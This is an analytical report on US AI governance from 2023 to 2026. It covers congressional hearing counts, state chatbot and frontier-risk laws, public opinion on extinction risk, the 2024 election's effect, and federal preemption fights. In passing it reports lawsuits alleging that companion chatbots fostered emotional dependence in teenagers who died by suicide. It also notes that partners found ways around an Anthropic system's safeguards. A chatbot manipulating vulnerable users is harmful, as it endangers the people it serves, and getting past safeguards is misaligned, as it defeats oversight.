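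Counts of bills in Congress differ just as much. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted 221 and MultiState counted 107. For 2023 and 2024 together, Stanford HAI counted 392, while the VCU Wilder School, a school of public affairs in Virginia, cites a Brennan Center count of over 150. The Wilder School says none of those bills became law, but Stanford HAI lists four that passed in 2024 alone. One possible reason is that the sources differ in how they count very large bills such as the annual defence authorisation, which can absorb several AI proposals that members first introduced separately. Stanford HAI warns that it may undercount laws for this reason.

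Years can therefore be compared safely only within one tracker, and preferably within one edition. The witness figures meet this standard because they all come from the 2026 edition. The regulation figures do not quite meet it, and the change from 59 to 58 is too small to mean anything anyway. The rise in state legislation between 2023 and 2025 is the best-supported finding because several trackers with different definitions all show it.

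### How much of the rise in hearings lasted?

The number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023. It was 102 in 2025, so about 74% of the increase remained after two years. The 2023 and 2025 counts are fairly comparable because both years were the first of a new Congress and neither was an election year.

The result depends on treating 2022 as normal, but the number of witnesses was already growing by then, from only 5 in 2017. If it had kept growing by the same number each year as it did from 2017 to 2022, it would have reached about 26 by 2025 without any surge. Compared with that trend, 69% of the jump remained in 2025. If it had kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would have reached 39, and the share falls to 59%. The exact share is uncertain, but on each of these assumptions more than half of the increase remained in 2025, under the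 new administration.

Stanford HAI charts the number of witnesses in 2024 without stating it, but other numbers in the same edition narrow the range. Its counts of witnesses by subject add up to 422 for 2017 to 2025. The four years with stated totals (2017, 2022, 2023 and 2025) account for 256, which leaves 166 for 2024 and the four years from 2018 to 2021. The 2024 total was therefore below 2023's unless 2018 to 2021 had fewer than 35 witnesses combined. It would also be below 2025's if those four years averaged more than 16 witnesses each.

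How we should interpret the fall from 131 to 102 depends on the 2024 figure. A figure between the two would suggest steady decline. A figure below both would mean that hearings dipped in an election year and then partly recovered, which fits the baseline and volatile-baseline readings better.

The same calculation makes little sense for state bills, because their number never fell. CAID's count rose by 264 in 2023, and by 2025 it was 593 above its 2022 level, more than twice the 2023 increase. The contrast with Congress fits Jones and Baumgartner's account, in which states advance an issue while national policy is stuck.

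### More bills, but a smaller share became law

MultiState counted 634 bills in 2024, of which 99 (about 16%) became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 (about 12%) became law. The number of bills rose by 91% and the number of laws by 45%.

The institutional friction that Baumgartner and colleagues studied would produce this pattern. A legislator can introduce a bill with little effort, but passing it takes committee time, votes in two chambers (Nebraska has only one) and a governor's signature.

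Legislative calendars may also explain part of the difference between the 2024 and 2025 rates. Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, and 23 of them let bills from 2025 carry over into 2026. Some of the 1,064 bills that had not become law by the end of 2025 could therefore still pass, so the 12% rate understates the share that will eventually become law. The 2024 rate may likewise include laws that were introduced as bills in 2023.

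The share of bills enacted nationally also depends on which states introduce them. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found that, in the five most common subject areas, New York considered 76 bills in 2025 and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. When New York's legislators introduce a lot of bills, the national rate falls even if no state has become less willing to pass laws on AI.

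MultiState also notes that on average less than 15% of all state bills become law, so the passage rate for AI bills was slightly high in 2024 and ordinary in 2025. The drop is therefore weak evidence that states were losing interest in AI. It is better evidence that the number of bills is a poor guide to how easy it is to pass laws, because bills nearly doubled while new laws came nowhere near becoming twice as easy to pass.

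### What the counts cannot show

A count of regulations includes measures that loosen rules as well as those that tighten them. Stanford HAI's total of 58 for 2025 covers both executive orders and agency rules, and 28 came from the Executive Office of the President. The 58 include the January order aimed at undoing agencies' work under Executive Order 14110, the December order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and an export-control rule on advanced chips and model weights, which the Biden administration issued in its last days and its successor rescinded in May. By this measure, federal activity in 2025 was about as high as in 2024, but its purpose had largely changed. Official attention to AI continued after White House support for regulation ended.

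The state figures also combine laws that tighten AI regulation with laws that limit or loosen it. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits how far government can restrict the use of computing, counts as an AI law. In 2026 Colorado passed a bill that substantially scaled back its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, one of the broadest AI laws in the country. In a simple tally, a state that enacts a strict law one year and removes most of its requirements the next appears twice as active as a state that enacts the law and keeps it.

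The mix of witnesses at congressional AI hearings also changed, which the total of 102 witnesses does not show. Industry's share rose from 27% in the 2023–24 Congress to 37% in 2025, while academia's fell from 25% to 15%. These shares do not show what the witnesses said, since companies do not all oppose regulation and academics do not all favour it.

Counts also don't reflect how important each measure is. Executive Order 14110 was broad, but it would add only one to the 2023 total. California's frontier AI law, which makes large developers disclose safety protocols and report incidents, counts the same as a law that sets up a study group. Researchers could address this by scoring each measure on whom it binds, what it requires and whether it adds or removes duties. MultiState has made a start by sorting its 144 laws, but they cover only one year, and measuring a trend would require the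 same scoring for every year since 2022.

The last difficulty is that too little time has passed to show whether the increase in congressional witnesses will last. If the increase is fading at a constant rate, and the figures for 2023 and 2025 are typical, it loses about 14% of its remaining size each year and would halve in a little under five years. Alternatively, hearings may have settled at around 102 witnesses a year. The figures for 2022, 2023 and 2025 fit both descriptions equally well.

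The first description implies about 80 witnesses in 2027, and the second implies 102. A couple of extra hearings could close that gap, so the 2027 figure is unlikely to show which description is right either. By 2029 the predictions would be 64 and 102, which is far enough apart to be informative if nothing else has raised or lowered attention by then. That assumption is doubtful because AI is changing so fast.

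## Did child safety and chatbots displace catastrophic risk?

Child safety and chatbots did not displace catastrophic risk in American state legislatures. In 2025 and 2026, fifteen states enacted chatbot laws, while California, New York and Illinois passed the first state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The subject of AI legislation changed, as the volatile-baseline reading predicts, but mostly because legislators added a new subject to the old one. Comprehensive laws, which cover many uses of AI at once, did become rare.

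### From lawsuits to chatbot laws

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Character.AI offers companion chatbots, which are designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, brought a similar case against OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 13 such cases by March 2026, most filed by parents. The plaintiffs allege that the products foster emotional dependence and lack safeguards such as age checks and parental controls.

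Federal officials and lawmakers reacted within weeks of the Raine case. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots' effects on children. Five days later Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee. In October Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

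Some states had acted earlier. Utah enacted HB 452 in March 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit but five months before the Raines'. The law requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and it restricts advertising in conversations and the sharing of chat logs with advertisers. As Gluck and colleagues note, it also gives providers a legal defence if they maintained certain governance measures, so companies have a reason to adopt those measures even though the law does not strictly require them.

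California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, became the main model for later bills. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, summarises its core duties. An operator of a companion chatbot must

- tell users that the chatbot is not human,
- maintain a protocol for users in a mental-health crisis, which includes referring people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services,
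- block sexual content for minors and remind them at least every three hours to take a break,
- report to the state's suicide-prevention office each year, starting in July 2027.

Anyone harmed by a violation can sue the operator. The law exempts customer-service systems, research assistants and workplace tools, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that one chatbot may serve several purposes, so it can be unclear when an exemption applies.

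Many more states followed in 2026. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted chatbot laws by late August, 11 of them from 2026. Republican governors signed four of the new laws, in Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington go further than California by requiring operators to remind all users every three hours, and minors every hour, that they are talking to a machine.

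In Congress, the House had passed the KIDS Act by then, and Senate committees had approved two narrower bills, one from Republican Ted Cruz and one from Democrat Edward Markey. The KIDS Act includes rules for chatbots that interact with minors. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe an earlier version of those rules that would require a chatbot to make clear that it is neither human nor a licensed professional.

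### How much of the agenda did chatbots take?

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, chatbots began to attract legislators' attention only in 2025, so a count of chatbot bills for 2023 or 2024 would be close to zero. Five states passed chatbot laws in 2025. By 12 March 2026, the forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, about half of them on companion chatbots. Democrats introduced 53% of the bills and Republicans 46%.

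Chatbots accounted for roughly one in eight state AI bills, based on the Free State Foundation's total of over 800. That is a large share for a subject that barely existed two years earlier, but most of the bills were about other subjects.

The best breakdown by subject covers 2025. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, uses a preliminary dataset of more than 1,000 state bills that students sorted by theme. It also lists the states that passed the most bills on each theme, and adding up those states' counts gives a minimum number of bills passed.

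| Theme | Bills introduced in 2025 | Bills passed (minimum) | Share passed (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector governance | 223 | 25 | 11% |
| Consumer protection | 113 | 10 | 9% |
| Transparency and labelling | 91 | 14 | 15% |
| Child safety | 72 | 17 | 24% |
| Biometrics and deepfakes | 64 | 18 | 28% |

Legislators introduced three times as many bills on government use and oversight of AI as on child safety. Catastrophic risk was not among the five most common themes, and it was not common in earlier years either. Gluck and colleagues found bills on the most powerful models in only five states in 2025: California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois.

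The shares of bills passed are more informative than the totals. At least a quarter of deepfake bills and nearly a quarter of child safety bills passed, compared with about a tenth of consumer protection bills. The public-sector figure is the least reliable because it covers only the five leading states, so the true share could be much higher.

### The catastrophic-risk laws that still passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, that version would have required developers of frontier models to be open about training and deployment, disclose their safety plans and report safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the condition that the legislature amend it to match SB 53, California's new frontier AI law, almost exactly. SB 53 defines catastrophe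 by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from one incident.

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026), they limit the definition of a "large frontier developer" to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These companies must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

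Illinois passed a third frontier law, SB 315, in 2026. Its legislators had several other proposals that year. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe SB 3261, which would require a developer to hire an outside auditor to check whether it followed its own safety plans. Two others, SB 3312 and HB 4799, would have exempted companies' reports to the attorney general about critical safety incidents from freedom-of-information requests.

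Chatbot laws are more common, and fifteen states had at least one by late August 2026. But none of the three frontier laws existed during the 2023 surge, so if laws passed are the only measure, catastrophic risk has gained ground since then. The frontier laws are modest, though. Gluck and colleagues note that the 2025 bills were narrower than California's vetoed 2024 bill, and New York then narrowed its act further.

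### Did legislators run out of time?

One explanation for the change of subject is that legislatures have limited time, so the hours committees spend on chatbots leave fewer for frontier AI. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan seem to support this when they write that chatbot transparency and child safety "absorb the oxygen" in state capitols.

Frontier bills became more common as chatbot bills multiplied, which suggests that displacement was not strong. Apart from California and New York, Gluck and colleagues named three states with frontier bills in 2025, and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan named six at the start of 2026: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Frontier bills also passed in the states that were busiest with chatbots. California's governor signed a frontier law and a chatbot law, SB 243, two weeks apart in autumn 2025, and New York enacted a chatbot law and the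 RAISE Act in the same year.

A weaker kind of displacement is harder to rule out. More than three states might have passed frontier laws if chatbots had never become an issue. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing states where the same committee received a frontier bill and a prominent chatbot bill with states where it received only a frontier bill. But there are so few frontier bills that this comparison might miss a real effect.

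Congress's record is little evidence of whether chatbots displaced catastrophic risk. Congress has advanced chatbot bills and passed no frontier AI law, but it also passed no frontier AI law in 2023 or 2024, when chatbot bills were not taking up its time.

Comprehensive AI laws did decline. In 2025 no state passed anything as broad as Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, and such bills became rarer still in 2026. Concern about chatbots is unlikely to be the main cause, because legislators seem to have lost confidence in broad AI laws before they turned to chatbots. Colorado's governor had doubts when he signed the 2024 law. In spring 2025 the law's sponsor tried to soften it, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill.

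### Do identifiable victims explain the shift?

Another explanation is substitution, in which legislators with time for both subjects still choose child safety because it has identifiable victims. A grieving parent can testify about what a chatbot wrote to their child, but catastrophic AI risk has no such witnesses yet.

Several facts support this. In the Florida figures, bills on child safety and deepfakes pass at high rates, and these are the two themes where legislators can most easily point to someone AI has harmed. The 2026 chatbot bills also closely follow the lawsuits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, their provisions against emotional manipulation and against designs that keep users talking can be traced to plaintiffs' complaints about the same features. Interest from both political parties is also consistent with this, since neither has an obvious reason to oppose protecting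 children.

The passage rates could also have other causes. A bill that makes it a crime to produce sexual deepfakes costs AI companies almost nothing, so few lobbyists will oppose it. Consumer-protection bills include rules on rents and health care that established industries have reason to fight. Separating the effect of industry opposition from the effect of identifiable victims would require comparing bills that impose similar costs on industry, where only some address harms to identifiable victims.

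Federal policy gives state legislators another incentive to choose child safety. The White House's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempts those on children's safety, according to legal conference slides by the law firm FKKS (2026). A legislator could choose the topic solely to avoid a conflict with the federal government. The exemption cannot explain the 2025 chatbot laws, which states had all passed before the order, but it may explain part of the growth in 2026.

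Substitution also does not explain why frontier laws passed at all. Gluck and colleagues found frontier bills in five states, and two of those states passed one in 2025, although no known disaster had harmed anyone. Five states are too few for a meaningful success rate, but legislators evidently will act on a future harm when the bill is modest and a sponsor persists. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate, took up a bill on chatbots in toys the following year, and the legislature passed that too.

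### Can child safety help frontier rules to pass?

The bridging explanation is that legislators and campaigners who come to AI through child safety may also support duties on developers that reduce catastrophic risk.

Four of the frontier bills from early 2026 combined rules on catastrophic risk with a duty to publish a plan for protecting children: Illinois's SB 3261, Nebraska's LB 1083, Tennessee's HB 1898 and Utah's HB 286. Three of those states had Republican legislatures, whereas the frontier laws of 2025 came from two states that Democrats controlled. Child safety may therefore have made frontier rules easier to propose in places where they would otherwise have had little support.

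But legislators may have added child protection to these four frontier bills after already deciding to introduce them. Better evidence of bridging would be testimony from child-safety groups in favor of the frontier provisions, or votes for a combined bill from legislators who had opposed a frontier bill on its own. California and New York passed their laws without child-protection plans, so bridging was not necessary for success in 2025.

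Chatbot laws could also spread regulatory tools that are useful for frontier AI. The Future of Privacy Forum found that Washington's HB 2225, which has since become law, included public disclosures about safety protocols or incidents. Gluck and Fryc track 19 kinds of provision in chatbot bills, including risk assessments, independent audits and testing. In late August, a pair of California bills that had passed one chamber contained 15 of the 19, the most on their list. A state that learns to check a company's report on self-harm will have some of the staff and procedures needed to check a report on cyberattacks.

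Most chatbot duties are too specific to do much about catastrophic risk directly. An operator that runs a companion service on another company's model can meet them without knowing how that company trained the model or who could steal its weights. The typical safeguard also takes effect only after a problem appears. In March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found many bills that would require a chatbot to offer crisis resources once a user expressed distress, but none that would require it to end a risky conversation automatically.

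Of the three explanations, substitution best accounts for the rise of chatbot laws, and displacement has the least support. Bridging is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly bills.

### How do people respond to warnings about extinction?

If identifiable victims move legislators, they may move voters too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each one, they saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling, with political action such as signing a petition in mind.

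Jobs scored highest, closely followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it ranked low because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an unprecedented danger to their own lives. They also report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI.

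The test has important limits. It measured which message people preferred, so a message could come last and still persuade many of them. It also used only three messages per theme, so one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental-health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Respondents also did not have to act on their preferences. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which casts some doubt on the top result.

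The distinction between existential and catastrophic risk also matters. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The frontier laws in California and New York cover AI-assisted weapons, so advocates can explain much of their purpose without mentioning extinction.

A British experiment also looked at behaviour. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, by the social movement research group Social Change Lab, set out plans for message trials in Britain and the United States. According to a campaigner's summary on an online forum, the British trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition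 for AI regulation.

Extinction messages came last in both countries, but the top message differed. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental messages, but well behind the environment in the British one. The British relationship messages were not specifically about children, so that trial does not show how well child safety would have done.

Advocates who talk about extinction probably do not harm the other causes. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. This is evidence that, in public opinion, concern about catastrophe does not displace concern about immediate harms. Testing whether chatbot stories displace concern about catastrophe would require a separate experiment.

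None of this research was about legislators. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. The frontier laws may have passed this way, through committed sponsors and specialist advocates, with little need for a message that mobilises the public. But a law that passes with little public attention has few voters to defend it if industry or the federal government later attacks it.

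### Did concern about loss of control halve?

Campaigners also say that the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that seeks to raise public concern about AI, found that the share of people worried about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If this were right, it would be strong evidence that catastrophic risk was a passing concern of 2023, whatever happened to concern about AI in general.

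The surveys do not support that conclusion. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. A single survey cannot show a two-year trend, so the 67% must come from an earlier one. The comparison is sound only if both surveys used the same question and answer options with similar samples in the same countries. Seismic did not include the fall among the key findings it announced in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025).

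Two Seismic researchers also contradicted it four months later. In their paper on messages, Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, citing Seismic's own 2025 survey as an example. The same survey can yield both 36% and about 60% only if the figures come from different questions or group the answers differently.

Grouping the response categories differently can produce a gap of that size on its own. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults from the summer of 2025. About 31% were extremely concerned about the loss of human oversight, 58% were at least very concerned, and 85% were at least somewhat concerned. If a later survey had identical results, comparing its 58% with the 85% from this one would suggest a 27-point fall in concern when nothing had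 changed.

Other evidence points to stable or rising concern, although it measures slightly different things. Repeated surveys of American adults found that general worry about AI rose from 2023 to 2024 and was at about the same level in early 2025. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post on surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, reports that awareness of existential risk from AI is growing faster than before, but this is based on few data points. People can be aware of a risk without worrying about it.

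In June 2026, the Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) and Seismic published a survey that found Swedes more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries Seismic surveyed in 2025. This does not establish a trend, because the difference could reflect the country, the year or both. To measure one, Seismic would have to ask new samples in the original five countries its 2025 question on loss of control.

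## How much of the 2025 reversal was due to one election?

The 2024 presidential election explains nearly all of the White House's reversals in 2025. It explains little of Congress's failure to pass a broad AI law, which began before the election, and only part of the turn away from safety in other countries. The view that 2023 set a lasting baseline therefore fits the US executive branch much better than it fits Congress or foreign governments.

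### What would Harris have done?

To isolate the effect of the presidential result, suppose Kamala Harris, Biden's vice-president, had won in November 2024 but every House and Senate race had ended as it did, with narrow Republican majorities in both chambers. The effect is the difference between federal AI policy at the end of 2025 in that world and in ours. Any change from Biden's policy at the end of 2024 to Harris's a year later would have happened anyway.

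Holding Congress fixed is artificial, because a Harris win would probably have brought in a few more Democrats. Those extra seats should not matter much, though, because Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and 2024 without passing a broad AI law, and Republicans already held the House.

Harris would almost certainly have kept Executive Order 14110, including its requirement that frontier AI developers report to the government. Congress could have made that requirement hard to keep by not renewing the Defense Production Act, the Cold War law it rested on, whose main powers were due to lapse in September 2025. Harris would have had no reason to have federal lawyers challenge state AI laws, and she could have vetoed a bill banning them.

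If Harris had won, new legislation would still have needed the Republican House and, for most bills, 60 votes in the Senate. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that suggests what the same Congress might have offered her. Two House members, one from each party, released it in June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and in return would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Harris might have got a similar bargain, but she could not have made Congress pass it.

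Harris's priorities would also have differed from those of the Bletchley summit. The AI Now Institute recalls that in a London speech as the summit opened, she called existential threats profound but insisted that governments also act on harms AI was already causing. In 2025 she would therefore most likely have kept the governance structures set up in 2023 and given more weight to discrimination, fraud and other present harms.

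### What the new president changed

*Vibe shifts*, a post on a venture capital firm's blog, Air Street Press, from the weeks before the inauguration, pointed out that the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Trump did so within hours of taking office. The promise makes it less likely that he revoked the order mainly because it was Biden's, since his party had singled out AI months earlier.

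A second order followed three days later, then a broad AI Action Plan in July 2025 and an order against state AI laws in December. A shift in public opinion or in expert views of the risk would not happen to coincide with inauguration day, so the timing is strong evidence that the election caused this part of the reversal. The new administration moved fast because it mostly used powers that did not require Congress. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by late August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented another 54. Most of the evidence for this was documents such as guidance, requests for information and programme announcements, and much less of it showed finished infrastructure or trained workers.

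The election changed the stated purpose of federal work on frontier AI more than it changed the work itself, and some of the work of 2023 continued under another name. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept testing models. All the evaluations that the Wilson Center lists are of Chinese systems, and one was done jointly with the British institute. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

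State governments, which the presidential result did not directly change, provide a rough comparison. The number of AI laws they passed kept growing in 2025 while the White House moved away from regulation, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states, all of which Trump carried in 2024, sued OpenAI in October. That would be hard to explain if opinion in his party had simply turned against holding AI companies to account.

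The comparison is imperfect, however. State legislators often act because Washington does not, so if a Harris administration had kept federal rules in place, states might have passed fewer laws. Colorado also changed course without a change of party. Its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the country's broadest AI law in 2024 but by the following summer supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

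### What had already changed by November 2024?

The best chance of a broad federal AI law came and went before the election. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a framework for AI legislation. Between September and December he held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from technology executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. He worked with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and the four published a roadmap in May 2024.

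The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and asked Senate committees to consider legislation in areas such as liability, high-risk uses and transparency. The committees still had to draft the bills, and the election was six months away. In Kingdon's terms, Schumer had a recognised problem and a willing leadership but no finished proposal.

The presidential result explains almost none of Congress's failure to pass a broad AI law. Conditions for one were about as good in 2023 as they were likely to get: Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer ran the effort himself, both parties took part, and the heads of the leading companies said they wanted rules. Even if Harris had won, Schumer would have lost control of the Senate's agenda in 2025 because Republicans won the chamber. Her victory would therefore have done little for the bill's chances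 that year, when it might otherwise have passed, since major laws often take several years.

Industry had changed its message too. The AI Now Institute notes that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and only fifteen months later was lobbying against a safety provision that the institute considers minor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned Congress about biological weapons in 2023 and published a long optimistic essay about AI in 2024. Air Street Press argues that the debate cooled because many predictions of dangerous capabilities had not come true, governments were already testing new models, and companies with uncertain business models needed to raise money. Air Street invests in AI companies and so has an interest in this account, but the account is at least consistent with the dates.

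Another of its reasons is that, as Trump's return looked more likely, technology companies presented themselves as champions of American values, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic opened their models to military use. This complicates the argument from dates, because companies can respond to an election before it happens, so a change in mid-2024 may still be partly a response to the result they expected. Anticipation doesn't explain OpenAI's lobbying well, though, because it targeted a California bill that a Democratic legislature and governor would decide.

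The Biden administration was also shifting its focus toward competition with China. In October 2024, less than two weeks before the vote, national security adviser Jake Sullivan gave a speech that presented the government as an enabler of frontier AI companies in that contest. A national security memorandum issued the same day treated a public programme that gives researchers access to computing power as a project for national competitiveness. The programme's supporters had first promoted it as a counterweight to the concentration of power in the AI industry. Had Harris won, she would have inherited this policy and probably kept it.

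### Did other governments move as well?

In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) argues that the Trump administration was a major cause of the wider retreat but not the only one. His best evidence is France, whose position changed even though Emmanuel Macron has been president since 2017. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them and favoured self-regulation by companies.

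One change in between was that France gained a leading AI company. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, and one of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the costs of complying with the act could kill the company. France had also started planning its summit before the American election. The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, emphasized investment and economic opportunity, which fitted a policy that was more than a year old. Vance's attack on talk of safety and the refusal of the United States and Britain to sign the summit's statement were new.

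The other cases are harder to read, partly because party control did change in some of them.

| Case | Change of party in power? | Move in 2025 | Sign of it before November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Summit centred on investment and opportunity | Strong: opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023 |
| European Union | Same Commission president, but Parliament moved right in June 2024 | Withdrew its AI liability directive and turned to "simplification" | Some: France was already questioning the directive |
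| Britain | Yes, from Conservative to Labour in July 2024 | Kept delaying its AI bill and renamed its AI Safety Institute | Some: the bill was missing from the programme of July 2024 |
| G7 | In three of seven members (the United States, Britain and Germany) | Leaders' statement on AI without the word "safety" | Little: its 2024 documents still discussed risks at length |

In Britain, unlike in the United States, the change of governing party should have pushed policy towards regulation. Labour had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, yet in early 2025 the new government published an action plan on AI's opportunities and no bill. That weakens the assumption that a Harris victory would have continued the 2023 agenda.

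The European Commission withdrew the AI liability directive within weeks of Trump's inauguration, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. Of the three causes the AI Now Institute names, only pressure from Trump depends on who won the US election. The other two are European voters' shift to the right and the growing treatment of AI as a security matter.

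The G7 statement of June 2025 looks like an effect of the American election more than any other case does. Kraus found that it did not mention deepfake fraud or biological threats, although the G7's 2023 code of conduct had called for tests for biological danger. Because the G7 works by consensus, one member can keep a topic out of a statement. The omissions are therefore much better evidence of what the United States would sign than of what the other six governments had come to believe.

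The United States also pressured foreign governments directly. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules or taxes harmed American companies, and his administration lobbied against implementing the AI Act. Leaders trying to protect trade or military aid had good reason to avoid a dispute over AI. Any foreign move after January 2025 could therefore be a delayed effect of the same election, and only moves made before November 2024 are safe evidence of another cause. By that standard, France is clear evidence that a government could turn away from safety rules without Trump, Britain and the EU are weaker evidence, and the G7 is not evidence of it.

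### What executive power could not reverse

Unlike revoking an executive order, displacing state laws (preemption) generally requires an act of Congress. Republicans tried to preempt state laws in 2025 by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to their tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill with the moratorium, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it.

The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, had negotiated a shorter version with a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn. When she abandoned the deal, he no longer had the votes and joined the majority. Still, the vote shows that the Congress that came in with Trump would not give him preemption even in a bill that Republicans were determined to pass. Supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill later in the year and failed again.

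Trump turned to an order instead. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December, repeals no state law. It directs federal agencies to work against such laws in several ways:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and the states on it lose access to part of their federal broadband money as far as the law allows.
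- Other agencies must consider making grants conditional on a state not passing or not enforcing such laws.
- The FTC must explain when federal rules against deception override state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers must draft a bill for a national framework that preempts conflicting state laws.

The order's exemption for child safety applies only to the draft bill, which may not propose to preempt state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. A state that chose to legislate on child safety to avoid conflict with the federal government therefore got less protection than it may have thought.

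The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts expected slow progress because the Commerce Department had to refer a law, the Justice Department had to sue and a court had to grant an injunction. However, the order's text does not make a referral a condition for suing. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March, but the department had still not released it in late April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block.

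Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was the only one the order named. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department did not mention the task force, and Axios got no answer when it asked whether the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). On 27 April, after xAI, the department and Colorado had jointly asked for a pause in the case, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court could rule on an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

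Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the law. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but Colorado politicians had been trying to soften the law for a year before the suit was filed, so federal action explains only part of the change. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that an FTC proposal in July singled out the old law even though Colorado had already repealed it.

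In August the Justice Department filed a statement backing xAI's arguments against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn real people's pictures into sexual images. Only one legislator had voted against the ban. The statement did not explicitly ask for an injunction, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. A district judge denied xAI an injunction on 4 September, citing the public interest and the law's bipartisan support. On 2 October an appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). This is the federal side's clearest success in court so far, but it is provisional and came in a company's lawsuit.

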